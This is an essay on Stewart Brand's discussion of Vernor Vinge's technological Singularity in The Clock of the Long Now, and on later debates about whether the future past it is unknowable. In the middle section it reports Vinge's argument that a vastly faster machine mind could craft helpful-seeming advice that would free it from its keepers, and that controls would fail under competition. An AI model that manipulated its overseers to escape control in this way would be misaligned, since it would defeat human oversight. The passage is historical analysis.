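# Stewart Brand on Vinge's Singularity in The Clock of the Long Now

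## Vinge's forecast and how it reached Stewart Brand

*The Clock of the Long Now* (1999) is a book by the American writer and editor Stewart Brand about responsibility over very long periods. In its fourth chapter, *The Singularity*, Brand discusses a forecast by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge held that people would soon create intelligence greater than their own, that this intelligence would take over technological progress, and that nobody living before the change could foresee what came after it. He called this turning point the Singularity. Brand is less interested in whether the forecast is right than in how expecting the Singularity affects people.

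Brand started the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools, books and gear, in 1968, and later co-founded Global Business Network, a consultancy that helped large organisations plan ten to twenty years ahead. Vinge taught at San Diego State University and had been selling stories since 1964. Many early internet users knew his novella *True Names* (1981), about people who meet under false identities in a computer-generated world. The forecast also reached Danny Hillis, who founded the company Thinking Machines and designed its supercomputer, the Connection Machine. According to *Rethinking Machines* (Standage, 2001), a few dozen living people could claim to have built the world's fastest computer, but only Hillis could also claim to have designed the slowest, a mechanical clock that should run for ten thousand years.

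To build that clock, Brand, Hillis and several friends set up the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, in 1996. Its purpose, according to the foundation's *The Clock and Library Projects*, is to foster long-term responsibility, and it began with two projects, the Clock and a Library for keeping knowledge over centuries. The musician Brian Eno, a founding board member, contributed the phrase "the long now", meaning a present wide enough that people feel responsible for everything in it. Another board member, the futurist Peter Schwartz, suggested a span of ten thousand years. The Ice Age ended and farming began about that long ago, and he thought people should look equally far ahead.

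### Event horizons and singularities

Vinge took an image from the physics of black holes, and Brand added a second one from the same field. The two images are easy to confuse.

A black hole forms when matter collapses so far that escaping it would require travelling faster than light. The sun would have to shrink to a radius of about three kilometres, and the Earth to a little less than one centimetre. The event horizon is the boundary of the region from which nothing can escape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), a person falling through it would notice nothing unusual, and no measurement made there could locate it. But if that person flashed a lamp at every tick of a watch, a distant observer would receive the flashes at longer and longer intervals, and would never receive the one from the crossing.

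The singularity lies deeper than the horizon, at the centre of the black hole, where general relativity predicts that matter reaches infinite density. Hawking explained in *Roger Penrose Public Lecture* that Einstein's equations are not defined there, so nobody can use them to work out what happens next. Whether the singularity is physical or only mathematical is an open question, and NASA's *Black Hole Anatomy* includes the possibility that the prediction marks the limits of relativity. The known laws fail at the singularity, though events hidden by the horizon may still obey them. Hawking added that this failure does not affect prediction elsewhere as long as a horizon surrounds the singularity.

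Vinge used language that fits both images, though they mean different things when applied to history. A future behind a horizon might be out of sight but still run on familiar principles, while a future past a singularity would need principles that nobody has yet.

### The forecast

Vinge later recalled in the magazine *Locus*, in an account reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The idea reached print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* that Vinge lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He compared the coming transition to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He also wrote that realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible, and that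 an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. It opens with four ways technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with the people using them, might wake up as a single entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that one could fairly call the user superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge saw this variety as a reason for confidence, because the forecast could still come true if any one route failed.

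Three of the four depend on better computer hardware, which had improved along a steady curve for decades. Vinge concluded, largely from that trend, that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

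The trend's value as evidence depends on how far computers were from the brain in 1993, and experts disagreed widely about that. Vinge reported on a workshop that Hillis's company, Thinking Machines, had held in August 1992. Most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, which gives 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's window. One minority thought the largest existing computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, so the shortfall might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold gain takes about fifteen years and a ten-billionfold gain about fifty. Machines would also need the right software, which Vinge expected to take many false starts, so he expected them to become self-aware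 only after the hardware had substantially overtaken the brain.

Vinge's forecast then moves from human-level machines to smarter ones. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired* (Kelly, 1995), Vinge called his vision "very narrow" beside the other apocalyptic ideas then in circulation. His claim was that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is a small leap to suppose that they will soon make, or cause to be made, smarter ones. (He was looser about dates there, and allowed fifty years.) Once such minds are doing the research, progress speeds up, and part of what they produce is still more intelligent minds, "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge gave no equation for this, but a simple case shows why a mathematician would use the word singularity. If one generation of minds took two years to build its successor, and each later generation took half as long as the one before,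 infinitely many generations would fit into four years.

Vinge looked to evolution for a precedent. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which runs its trials in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that minds running such simulations at much higher speed would differ from people as people differ from other animals. He also quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who had argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines and set off an intelligence explosion. Good had called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge saw no hope of meeting that condition, because such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

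Prediction fails at this point in the argument. Vinge wrote that the Singularity is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", which uses the word in the physicist's sense. A few paragraphs later he described something closer to a horizon. "Hard" science fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology could do, had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once place their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations reached the unknowable quite soon.

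Vinge thought it was possible to see a little way past the wall. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that merely runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind. A dog's mind running at very high speed, he suggested, might never add up to human insight. He thought the best available guesses about the world after the Singularity came from thinking about the strong form. His own guesses included minds that exchange thoughts at far greater bandwidth than speech, and selves that can be copied, merged, enlarged or shrunk. These guesses are hard to reconcile with his statement to Kelly that things beyond the point are "completely unknowable".

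In Vinge's account, fast technological change is not evidence of a Singularity unless it leads to minds better than human ones. The mathematician John von Neumann had talked in the 1950s of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote. Without it, there would be only a glut of technical riches that people never properly absorbed. Vinge also described what would happen if the Singularity failed to arrive. In the early 2000s, engineers would find themselves unable to automate the increasingly complex work of chip design, and hardware would level off. There would be very powerful machines, but nothing would wake up. People would probably regard the period as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

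Vinge thought the Singularity was unavoidable if it was possible at all. Advances in automation bring such economic, military or even artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first", and progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and feared it. He thought precautions would fail too. A mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have years of its own time to devise helpful advice that would also set it free. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. The only legal ban Vinge mentioned comes from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He reasoned from incentives alone and did not examine any real technology that governments had tried to restrain.

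Vinge still thought people might be able to make events less harmful than they would otherwise be, because "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions." He compared this to starting an avalanche and warned that the right nudge may not be obvious. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building artificial minds, but admitted that he could not show it. In 2007 he still thought a Singularity was the most likely outcome of the next few decades, as Brand reported in *Non-Singularity scenarios*.

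### From Vinge to Brand and Hillis

Brand met the idea in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), in which people who had been sealed off from time emerge to find that the rest of humanity has vanished, shortly after a burst of ever-faster invention. Brand wrote in 1993 that the vision had "haunted" him since he read it. That year he was guest-editing the Summer issue of *Whole Earth Review*, the magazine that had grown out of his catalogue. Brand (1993) told readers that the issue had no theme and simply collected what he had found most interesting the previous winter. He asked Vinge for a piece on his current views. Vinge answered that he had just presented a paper on the subject at the NASA symposium, and later sent a revised version. It missed the Summer issue and ran in the Winter one, followed by William Calvin's "Cautions on the Superhuman Transition", according to the contents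 list of Whole Earth Review (1993).

In his introduction to the magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), Brand had already moved away from Vinge's question. He was persuaded that the acceleration of technological acceleration was "even now distorting human institutions and expectations, whether or not" a metaphorical event horizon lay ahead. His concern therefore did not depend on Vinge's dates or on the forecast coming true. He gave no example of the distortion, and he blamed it on acceleration itself. He made the stronger claim, that the mere prospect of a Singularity changes behaviour, later, in the 1999 chapter.

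Vinge had said something similar in the essay that Brand was introducing. He expected the Singularity to "loom vaster and vaster over human affairs" as it approached, until the idea became commonplace. He also expected other creative people to run into the difficulty that science-fiction writers had met first. But he treated these as signs that the event was near, while Brand treated the distortion as a problem in its own right. Vinge did admit that he would be more comfortable regarding such events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

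Hillis became interested in slowness through his work making computers faster. He told Smith (2000) that his customers always wanted more speed, "So I naturally began to think of slower as the unnoticed frontier." In 1993, the year of Vinge's paper, he proposed a very large mechanical clock that would tick once a year, bong once a century and send out a cuckoo every millennium. He explained then that people had talked about what would happen by the year 2000 when he was a child and were still talking about it thirty years later, so the future had been shrinking by one year per year for his entire life.

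Two years later, in the *Wired* essay *The Millennium Clock*, Hillis (1995) wrote that the shortening of the future came from more than round numbers. Graphs of population, atmospheric carbon dioxide, internet addresses and megabytes per dollar all seemed to rise toward a vertical line just past the turn of the century, and he named that line: "The Singularity. The end of everything we know." A quantity that doubles at regular intervals never reaches such a line, however steep its graph becomes. Hillis used Vinge's word but did not mention superhuman intelligence, which was Vinge's condition for it. By Vinge's own test, this is von Neumann's singularity, in which many trends rise together, and Brand's talk of acceleration in 1993 is of the same kind.

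Hillis drew a practical worry from it, asking why anyone should bother making plans if everything is about to change. He countered with a story about New College, Oxford, where nineteenth-century carpenters replaced the dining hall's beams with oaks that the builder had planted for the purpose in 1386. Then he described the clock. In the interview *The Clock of the Long Now*, Brand (1998) put the worry in moral terms: when fast change makes the future unpredictable, people feel that they are "not really responsible because it's such a black hole", and Hillis wanted an instrument that stood outside the rising curves and kept pace with the seasons.

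The clock does not make the future more predictable, and Hillis did not claim it would. He accepted that the future might be as hard to foresee as Vinge said, but still planned for it. He recalled describing the clock over dinner to Jonas Salk, the developer of the polio vaccine, who asked what question he was really trying to ask. Hillis had thought of the clock as an answer, though he was not sure to what. In the essay, he eventually replied, "I cannot imagine the future, but I care about it."

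## What Brand argues in the book

Brand wrote *The Clock of the Long Now* to ask how people could make long-term thinking "automatic and common instead of difficult and rare". For the book's purposes, the clock is "strictly notional", a device for thinking about time, and he invites readers to count themselves among its builders. In chapter 4 he considers the idea that nobody can know anything about the world a few decades ahead, which would make planning for the year 12000 seem a waste of effort.

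### The chapter

Brand begins by asking why the comparison to a black hole appeals so much to people who study the future. He thinks a good metaphor brings out what is essential and hides distractions, such as how good something is supposed to be for you. The Singularity metaphor therefore leaves aside the benefits of new technology and answers one question: "What happens if our technology just keeps accelerating?"

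He then turns to the mystery of the vanished human race in Vinge's *Across Realtime* (1991), a volume of three linked stories that includes *Marooned in Realtime*. The survivors work out from records that inventions which had once taken years were arriving in months and then days, until the records stopped. They call whatever happened next the Singularity, because extrapolation fails there and the models needed to understand it are too hard for human minds. In a 1985 afterword, Vinge predicted that a Singularity would happen in the real world within his readers' lifetimes.

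By 1999, according to Brand, some enthusiasts had settled on a date of about 2035 for what they called the "techno-rapture", a play on the Christian belief that God will lift the faithful out of the world. He does not name them. They disagreed about the cause:

- Supporters of nanotechnology, or molecular engineering, expected an "assembler breakthrough", the invention of tiny, very fast machines that copy themselves.
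- Others expected computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology to speed one another up until they fused into a new order of life.
- Vinge expected it to be superhuman intelligence, in machines or in people enhanced by them.
- The internet might "suddenly awaken", a possibility that Vinge had also raised.

An assembler need not think, so it would not count as a Singularity for Vinge, who made superhuman intelligence the essence of the idea. Brand reports that Hillis and many others used the word as shorthand for the acceleration and convergence of technology, and he does the same. Even Long Now's *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen* (2007), a notice for a talk Vinge gave there, keeps to this usage and compares "technology acceleration" to the approach to a black hole's centre. The broader definition let Brand describe the effects of acceleration in the present tense, because people in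 1999 could already feel technology accelerating, though superhuman intelligence had not arrived.

Brand argues that people had begun to speak of the near future in months instead of years, and of the distant future in years instead of decades or centuries. They treated what lay beyond the imagined event horizon "as not just unknown, but unknowable". Speed became glamorous, and behavior that might once have looked reckless now passed for "swift and decisive action".

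Brand also uses the black hole to describe strain. Its gravity stretches a falling traveller "like taffy", and Brand thinks the accelerating future pulls at people in the same way while parts of them resist. He fears that society could split too. Some people would follow each new technology over the horizon and out of sight, while the rest would feel the pull without being able to see its source. Only those near the leading edge would understand the world. Brand returned to this worry in *Is Technology Moving Too Fast?* (2000), an essay for *Time*. His horizon divides groups of people alive at the same time, and those in front still understand what they are doing, whereas Vinge's separates the present from a future that no unaided human can see.

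Brand ends the chapter by assuming, without giving reasons, that humanity will "dodge it or finesse it in reality". He writes that one way to do so is to warn about the Singularity early and begin to build in correctives. He does not answer Vinge's argument that competition would make the Singularity unavoidable if it was possible at all.

### The argument from expectation

Brand never sets his case out formally. Put together from the chapter and from Brand's 1998 interview with the website Edge, it runs roughly as follows:

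1. Many people expect technology to accelerate until, within a few decades, nobody can foresee what comes next.
2. People who expect this treat the time after that point as unknowable, and not merely as unknown.
3. People do not plan for a time they think unknowable, and do not feel responsible for it.
4. With only the near future left to act in, they come to see haste as a virtue.
5. These habits do harm whether or not the Singularity arrives.

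Therefore society needs correctives now, and need not first settle whether the forecast is true.

Brand's argument depends on the difference between "unknown" and "unknowable". A planner can still study an unknown future, insure against it or prepare for several versions of it. Brand's employer, Global Business Network, sold that kind of preparation. In a passage of the book reprinted by the website Centauri Dreams, he explains that near-impossible futures vastly outnumber the few "probable" ones, and that one of the near-impossible ones usually happens. Forecasters and novelists therefore miss the real future even in ordinary times. Brand still thought scenarios were worth writing, and said the work went deeper when novelists, including Vinge, joined his clients' workshops. He had never treated failure to predict as a reason to stop planning, and he complains that the Singularity gives other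 people a reason to stop.

The chapter offers no data for any of this. The remark about months and years is an impression, unsupported by a survey, dates or a named person who abandoned a plan. Even if the impression is right, the Singularity may not be the cause. In its 1998 project summary, Long Now listed accelerating technology, markets, elections and personal multitasking as possible sources of civilization's "pathologically short attention span", but not the expectation of a Singularity. Hillis also fits the argument poorly, since he adopted Vinge's word and responded by designing a clock to run for ten thousand years.

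Brand intends his correctives to offset short-sightedness, which would be worth doing even if Vinge was wrong. In the chapter's last sentence, he also intends them to help humanity escape the Singularity, a purpose they can serve only if something like Vinge's forecast is true.

### How growth can reach infinity on a date

The chapter's only quantitative reasoning is in the caption to a slide that Tom McKendree prepared in 1994 at Hughes Aircraft, a military contractor. People used the slide to discuss contracting during what defence planners called the Revolution in Military Affairs, the expected effect of fast-moving technology on weapons and war. According to Brand's caption, the slide shows a series of technologies, each more powerful than the last and replaced sooner. Under Moore's law, the observation that computer chips double in capability at regular intervals, growth is exponential.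 When the intervals shrink, growth becomes "hyperexponential".

The caption gives no figures, so this example uses invented ones to show the difference. In it, each technology multiplies capability by ten, and successive technologies last 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 years, and so on. The last column of the table shows the result if every tenfold rise took 16 years.

| Technology | Lasts (years) | Ends in year | Capability with shrinking intervals | Capability at a steady rate |
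|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 24 | 100 | 32 |
| 3 | 4 | 28 | 1,000 | 56 |
| 4 | 2 | 30 | 10,000 | 75 |
| 5 | 1 | 31 | 100,000 | 87 |

The infinite series of intervals 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … adds up to 32 years, so growth becomes unlimited within a period in which steady growth would produce only a hundredfold gain. Capability rises tenfold each time the years remaining fall by half. At the end of each interval, it equals (32 ÷ (32 − *t*)) raised to the power 3.32, where *t* is the number of years elapsed and 3.32 is the base-2 logarithm of 10. As *t* approaches 32, the divisor approaches zero, and the formula has no value at year 32, which is therefore a singularity in the mathematical sense.

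No real process could follow the pattern to the end. The twentieth technology in the series would last about sixteen minutes, too short to build anything with it. The formula's failure at year 32 shows that the pattern must break down before then, but not what would replace it. The arithmetic also doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence. Vinge expected the intervals to shrink because smarter minds would do the research faster, but the slide's caption has no explanation for why they shrink.

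After the book came out, Brand presented a similar idea in a keynote at the South by Southwest festival in Austin, Texas. CyberScene's *Ruby Tuesday* (2000), a diary of the event, dates the talk to 14 March 2000. According to Austin Chronicle's *Keeping the World Safe for Internet Time*, Brand combined Moore's law with Metcalfe's law, which holds that the power of a network grows as the square of the number of people on it. He speculated that if both continued, they would produce a "social Singularity", a hyperexponential process that reaches infinity in finite time. He called it a possible extinction event, which is starker than anything in chapter 4. The Chronicle's reporter was not sure what infinity would mean in social terms.

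As reported, the conclusion does not follow from the two laws. Suppose the number of internet users doubles every year. Its square then doubles every six months, and multiplying that by chips that double every eighteen months gives a quantity that doubles about every four and a half months. Because that doubling time never changes, the growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. A singularity would require each gain to shorten the next doubling time. Brand may have made that argument on stage, but the report does not include it.

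### The Clock and the Library

Brand's remedy was "some mechanism or myth" that would encourage people to take responsibility over centuries, and Long Now proposed a clock that would be both. The mechanism is a mechanical digital computer. Gears wear down over centuries, which changes their ratios, so Hillis replaced them with a binary adding device that needs no electricity and that people with Bronze Age tools could repair. Sunlight at noon corrects any drift. The myth depends on people hearing about the clock or visiting it. Brand hoped the clock would do for time what photographs of the whole Earth had done for the environment. In the Edge interview, he credited those photographs with starting the ecology movement because it took off about a year later, but that timing is weak evidence that they caused it.

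Brand saw the very long view as a way to improve decisions whose effects fall within decades, and did not expect people to make detailed plans for the year 12000. Most of his firm's clients treated twenty years as the deep future, but he said that for a civilization "20 years is tomorrow afternoon." He told Edge that once people were comfortable asking what they wanted to do for those living ten thousand years from now, they would probably do other things too, such as putting more money into schools.

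He also said that the foundation looked at "arithmetic time instead of exponential time", which was why it matched ten thousand years of past with ten thousand years of future. In the invented series of technologies, someone who measures time by the amount of change finds as much time in the 8 years of the second technology as in the 16 years of the first, and an endless amount in the final year. Nothing after year 32 appears on that scale. In arithmetic time, which the clock counts however fast computers change, the final year is one year long and another follows it.

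Brand gave the example that the web was hard to foresee even ten months ahead, let alone ten years, but "You can say more about the future of agriculture in a hundred years". He did not say what one could predict about farming, so the example only illustrates his point. It still weakens the idea of a single horizon that hides everything after a certain date, because how far ahead people can see depends on the subject. The example works best with Brand's definition of the Singularity, because if superhuman minds took over research, as Vinge expected, they could transform farming too.

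The Library was to supply knowledge to go with the clock's sense of time. The foundation's plans included looking after scientific studies that run for centuries and keeping a "Responsibility Record" of policy decisions with long-term consequences. That record addresses Brand's worry about responsibility more directly than the clock does, since later generations could use it to see who had decided what. The Library was also a response to the data already being lost. Brand (1999), in *Escaping the Digital Dark Age*, put the half-life of digital data at about five years and pointed to satellite images from the 1960s and early 1970s on tapes that nobody could read any more.

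In a review of the book, *Lift buttons, libraries and the Bible Belt* (1999), the physicist and Nobel laureate P. W. Anderson called the need for the Library "palpable" and the rationale for the Clock "less evident". He argued that monuments get their meaning from the cultures that build them, and that later groups can attach quite different meanings to them. Stonehenge already attracts exactly the kind of irrationality that the foundation hoped to combat. Long Now has gone ahead with the Clock, building the full-size version inside a mountain in west Texas with money from Jeff Bezos. In *Danny Hillis answers frequently asked questions about the 10,000-year clock* (February 2024), Hillis said he expected it to be fully operational "in the next few years".

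### Pace layers

Elsewhere in the book, Brand explains why a civilization might survive very fast change. He divides it into six layers, which *Pace Layers Thinking* (Brand and Saffo, 2015) lists from fastest to slowest as fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. Long Now's *Pace Layering* (2025), a lightly edited version of the book's chapter, describes how they interact. Brand took the principle from ecologists studying how natural systems absorb shocks. In a conifer forest, a needle changes within a year, the crown of a tree over several years, a stand of trees over a couple of centuries and the whole forest over a thousand years. The quick parts respond to a shock, and the slow parts can carry on as before.

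Fast layers try things out, and slower ones adopt a few of the results, sometimes gradually and sometimes through a revolution. Fashion, for example, leads commerce to change car models every year. Commerce creates wealth that can pay for new infrastructure, but roads and sewers take too long to repay ordinary investors, so governments have to provide guaranteed bonds or monopolies. Slow layers also limit what the fast ones may do. Culture, for example, can slow the others down. In the mid-twentieth century, campaigners for historic preservation established that a building's tenants could change at the speed of commerce but the building itself could not.

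Brand argues that trouble starts when one layer forces its pace on another. If governments let commerce exploit nature at commercial speed, they lose forests, fisheries and aquifers. He blames the fall of the Soviet Union partly on leaders who imposed five-year plans on both commerce and art. He also thought global markets and digital networks were already speeding up commerce, which he believed should absorb such shocks without disturbing the slower pace of governance and culture.

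The evidence for the model consists of examples like these. Brand joked in 2015 that the diagram was "a data free document". In *Pace Layers*, the novelist Bruce Sterling, who uses the idea, calls it unscientific and impossible to falsify. A reader can use the model to decide what to look for, but not to calculate how large a shock a society can take.

Brand draws a reassuring conclusion from this. In the chapter that Long Now republished, he tells readers not to fear that runaway feedback loops, "such as the Singularity", will crash the whole system, since such disruption "can usually be isolated and absorbed". Yet in chapter 4 he calls the Singularity "a frightening prospect for humanity". The two statements are consistent if the slow layers protect a society only while people maintain them. Haste would then be dangerous because it leads people to neglect governance and culture, and the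 Clock and Library would be attempts to strengthen the slow layers.

That reading fits a Singularity of faster chips and shorter product cycles, which begins in commerce and might stay there, much better than it fits Vinge's version, which involves minds that outthink people. Such minds could draft laws, create culture and re-engineer living things at their own speed, and no layer would then be slow enough to keep the others stable.

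## Whether the future past the Singularity is unknowable

People might foresee some of what superhuman minds would do even if no institution could keep pace with them. Vinge had called the world after the Singularity "completely unknowable", and in 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to find out how literally he meant it. Hanson invited 34 people to comment in an online symposium, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. An open debate followed from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped technology would transform human life.

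### Vinge's critics in 1998

Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly, whereas humans can and already have general theories of language, logic and computation that cover minds very unlike their own. He expected foresight to fade gradually, as it always has, rather than stop at a sharp boundary. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become "a mental block" for clever people who might otherwise think about the subject, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it to end discussions.

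Hanson's argument gives more reason to think people could eventually understand a superior mind than to think they could predict it in time. Someone who needs a year to follow a plan that a machine made in a second will not be ready for the machine's next plan.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that writers tended to combine under the word "Singularity": that progress would become almost vertical on a graph, that superintelligence would arrive, and that the result would be unpredictable. He doubted the third even if the first two were true. If nothing could be known about the world after the Singularity, he argued, nobody would have a reason to steer towards a good one, because nobody could tell which actions would help. He thought that superintelligence would spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and that competing agents would still follow some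 economic logic. Most importantly, he expected its builders to influence its values, and a powerful enough mind to arrange the world to suit those values. A list of the values that influential people were likely to hold when it was built would therefore give a fairly short list of possible futures.

This works only if the builders pass on the values they intend, and Bostrom acknowledged that they might make a serious mistake. Vinge had argued in 1993 that people would not keep control. But he had also hoped that they could set good initial conditions, which requires some of the foresight Bostrom was defending.

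Michael Nielsen, a physicist, argued that a forecaster need only show that some futures are likelier than others. Physics already rules some out. Even a superintelligence probably cannot signal faster than light, because anyone who could would also be able to send messages into the past. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. People may therefore discover more limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be. Social, political and economic institutions matter more to most planners than these physical limits do, but Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could find similar limits on them.

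Vinge conceded a good deal. He noted that people he met usually doubted that anyone could build a human-level mind at all, whereas this group mostly attacked his claim about unknowability. He agreed with Nielsen that some clearly stated goals are unattainable, and told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against him. He still thought a mild form of the claim was "very credible", namely that progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from past progress and harder to understand. His intuition favoured the strong form, but he had come to find a more "level-headed" picture plausible too, in which the conscious part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, while coordinating vast amounts of information below the level of awareness. It would resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition.

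He also said he had never meant that anything would become infinite. On rebuking his fans, he replied that he too enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the change came gradually, it would be "a matter of life and death that we do so".

In Brand's terms, Vinge now described a future that was mostly unknown and only perhaps unknowable. Brand's chapter, published the following year, is about people who held that this future was unknowable, a claim Vinge no longer insisted on.

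Hanson said he was mostly satisfied and turned to timing. He wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman minds might transform the world over a billion years, but that Vinge thought it likely within a few years of their appearance. Hanson understood the theory behind this to be that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster, and he raised two problems with it. Progress had accelerated enormously over a hundred thousand years in which brains got no faster, and computers had become enormously faster over the last century without much effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney, another member of the list, replied that computers might so far have done too small a share of the world's thinking to matter. If so, Hanson's second point weakens as that share grows.

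Vinge responded with three scenarios instead of defending his timing: no Singularity, an abrupt one (a "hard takeoff"), or a gradual one (a "soft takeoff"). On 15 September 1998, he thought a very hard takeoff arising from finely distributed computer systems was most likely. He thought the second most likely outcome was no Singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity.

### Sterling and Kurzweil at Long Now

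The Long Now Foundation later hosted talks by a sceptic and then by an enthusiast. The sceptic, Bruce Sterling, spoke in June 2004 on "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole". As Brand summarised it, Sterling called the Singularity "an end-of-history notion" that was showing its age, since it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. Sterling added that computer networks had grown wildly but water networks had not, and people faced a shortage of water. It was early to declare that the forecast had failed, since Vinge had predicted the Singularity for some time between 2005 and 2030.

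Sterling's better objection was that nobody had defined "intelligence". He said a writer who leaves the main term vague can easily "divide by zero" and arrive at infinite speed. Vinge had already dropped the idea of infinity, but he still needed to say what makes one mind greater than another, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the Singularity has happened.

Sterling also predicted that people living after the Singularity would not feel that they were "post" anything, and would find most of their world banal. He expected several Singularities on different schedules, and said it would be messy. He offered the atomic bomb as a precedent, a sudden and world-changing invention that had since blended in with other tools and problems.

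None of this shows that anyone could have foreseen the banal world. Office work bores many of the people who do it, but a medieval farmer could not have described it. Sterling also assumed that people would be there to be bored, while Vinge thought the destruction of humanity was a possible side effect. Sterling's point is a stronger argument against a last date for planning than against an unknowable future. If people cross one technological horizon after another without noticing, like the traveller falling into a black hole, they will still need plans after each one.

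In *Kurzweil's Law* (September 2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that the future was far more predictable than either man supposed. He showed many graphs of information technologies improving exponentially. He said that when one technology reaches its limits, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. Nobody can know the fate of a single project, but the combined result of very many projects is "knowable in surprising detail". The dot-com crash was not visible on his chart of American e-commerce revenue.

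Kurzweil thought the overall rate of progress doubled about every ten years. Suppose the coming decade runs at twice today's rate, the next at four times, and so on. Ninety years then bring

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 512) = 10 × 1,022 = 10,220

years of progress at today's rate, about the whole period for which Hillis designed the Clock. Half of it falls in the ninth decade. A tenth decade raises the total to 20,460. If the first decade runs at today's rate instead, ninety years bring only 5,110 and the ten-thousand mark comes a decade later, so the result does not depend much on the method of counting.

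According to Long Now's summary, Kurzweil equated those ninety years with the *last* 10,000 years, which contained much less progress than 10,000 years at today's rate would. If the rate had always doubled every decade, all progress so far would add up to 10 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 20 years at today's rate, and the next decade alone would match it.

Growth with a fixed doubling time never reaches a singularity. In Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), the statement of a wager on artificial intelligence, Kurzweil described faster growth, writing that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. This hyperexponential growth still reaches no singularity, because the doubling times would have to shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. They shrink roughly in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and the sum of that series grows without limit. If each doubling took half as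 long as the one before, the sum would be finite, as in 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2.

Kurzweil's forecasts show the limits of his method. He expected that by 2010 computers would have disappeared into clothing and bodies, and devices would project images straight onto the retina. Computing did become much cheaper, but in 2010 most people were looking at phones and laptops. A forecaster can correctly predict the amount of computing and still be wrong about how people will use it, which is what planners usually need to know. One of the organisers asked him, through Kevin Kelly, whether anything would or should remain slow. After a very long pause, Kurzweil said that even meditation would go quicker, though "it might SEEM slow", an answer that leaves no place for Brand's pace layers.

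### Three claims under one name

Vinge and Kurzweil both expected a Singularity, but Vinge thought the future beyond it could not be predicted, while Kurzweil had already forecast the path to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had taken part in Hanson's symposium, explained this difference in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He distinguished three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

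| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind could know what they will do, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable |
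| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, and intelligence surges far past the human level |

Yudkowsky argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims tend to conflict. Extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 requires predicting what a superhuman mind will do, which the event-horizon school calls impossible. It also requires assuming that progress will keep its old pace when much faster minds take over the research, which the intelligence-explosion school denies.

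To illustrate the strong event-horizon claim, Yudkowsky gave the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move, but a much weaker player could have predicted that it would beat them. People can predict an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it, and Bostrom's argument from values also relies on this.

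Much of the earlier disagreement looks different once the claims are separated. Hanson, Bostrom and Nielsen attacked the strong event-horizon claim, and Vinge retreated to the core one. Hanson's questions about timing concerned the intelligence explosion. Kurzweil defended the strong form of accelerating change. Sterling's remark about dividing by zero applies to anyone who draws a curve of "intelligence" rising to infinity, but not to Kurzweil's graphs of transistor prices.

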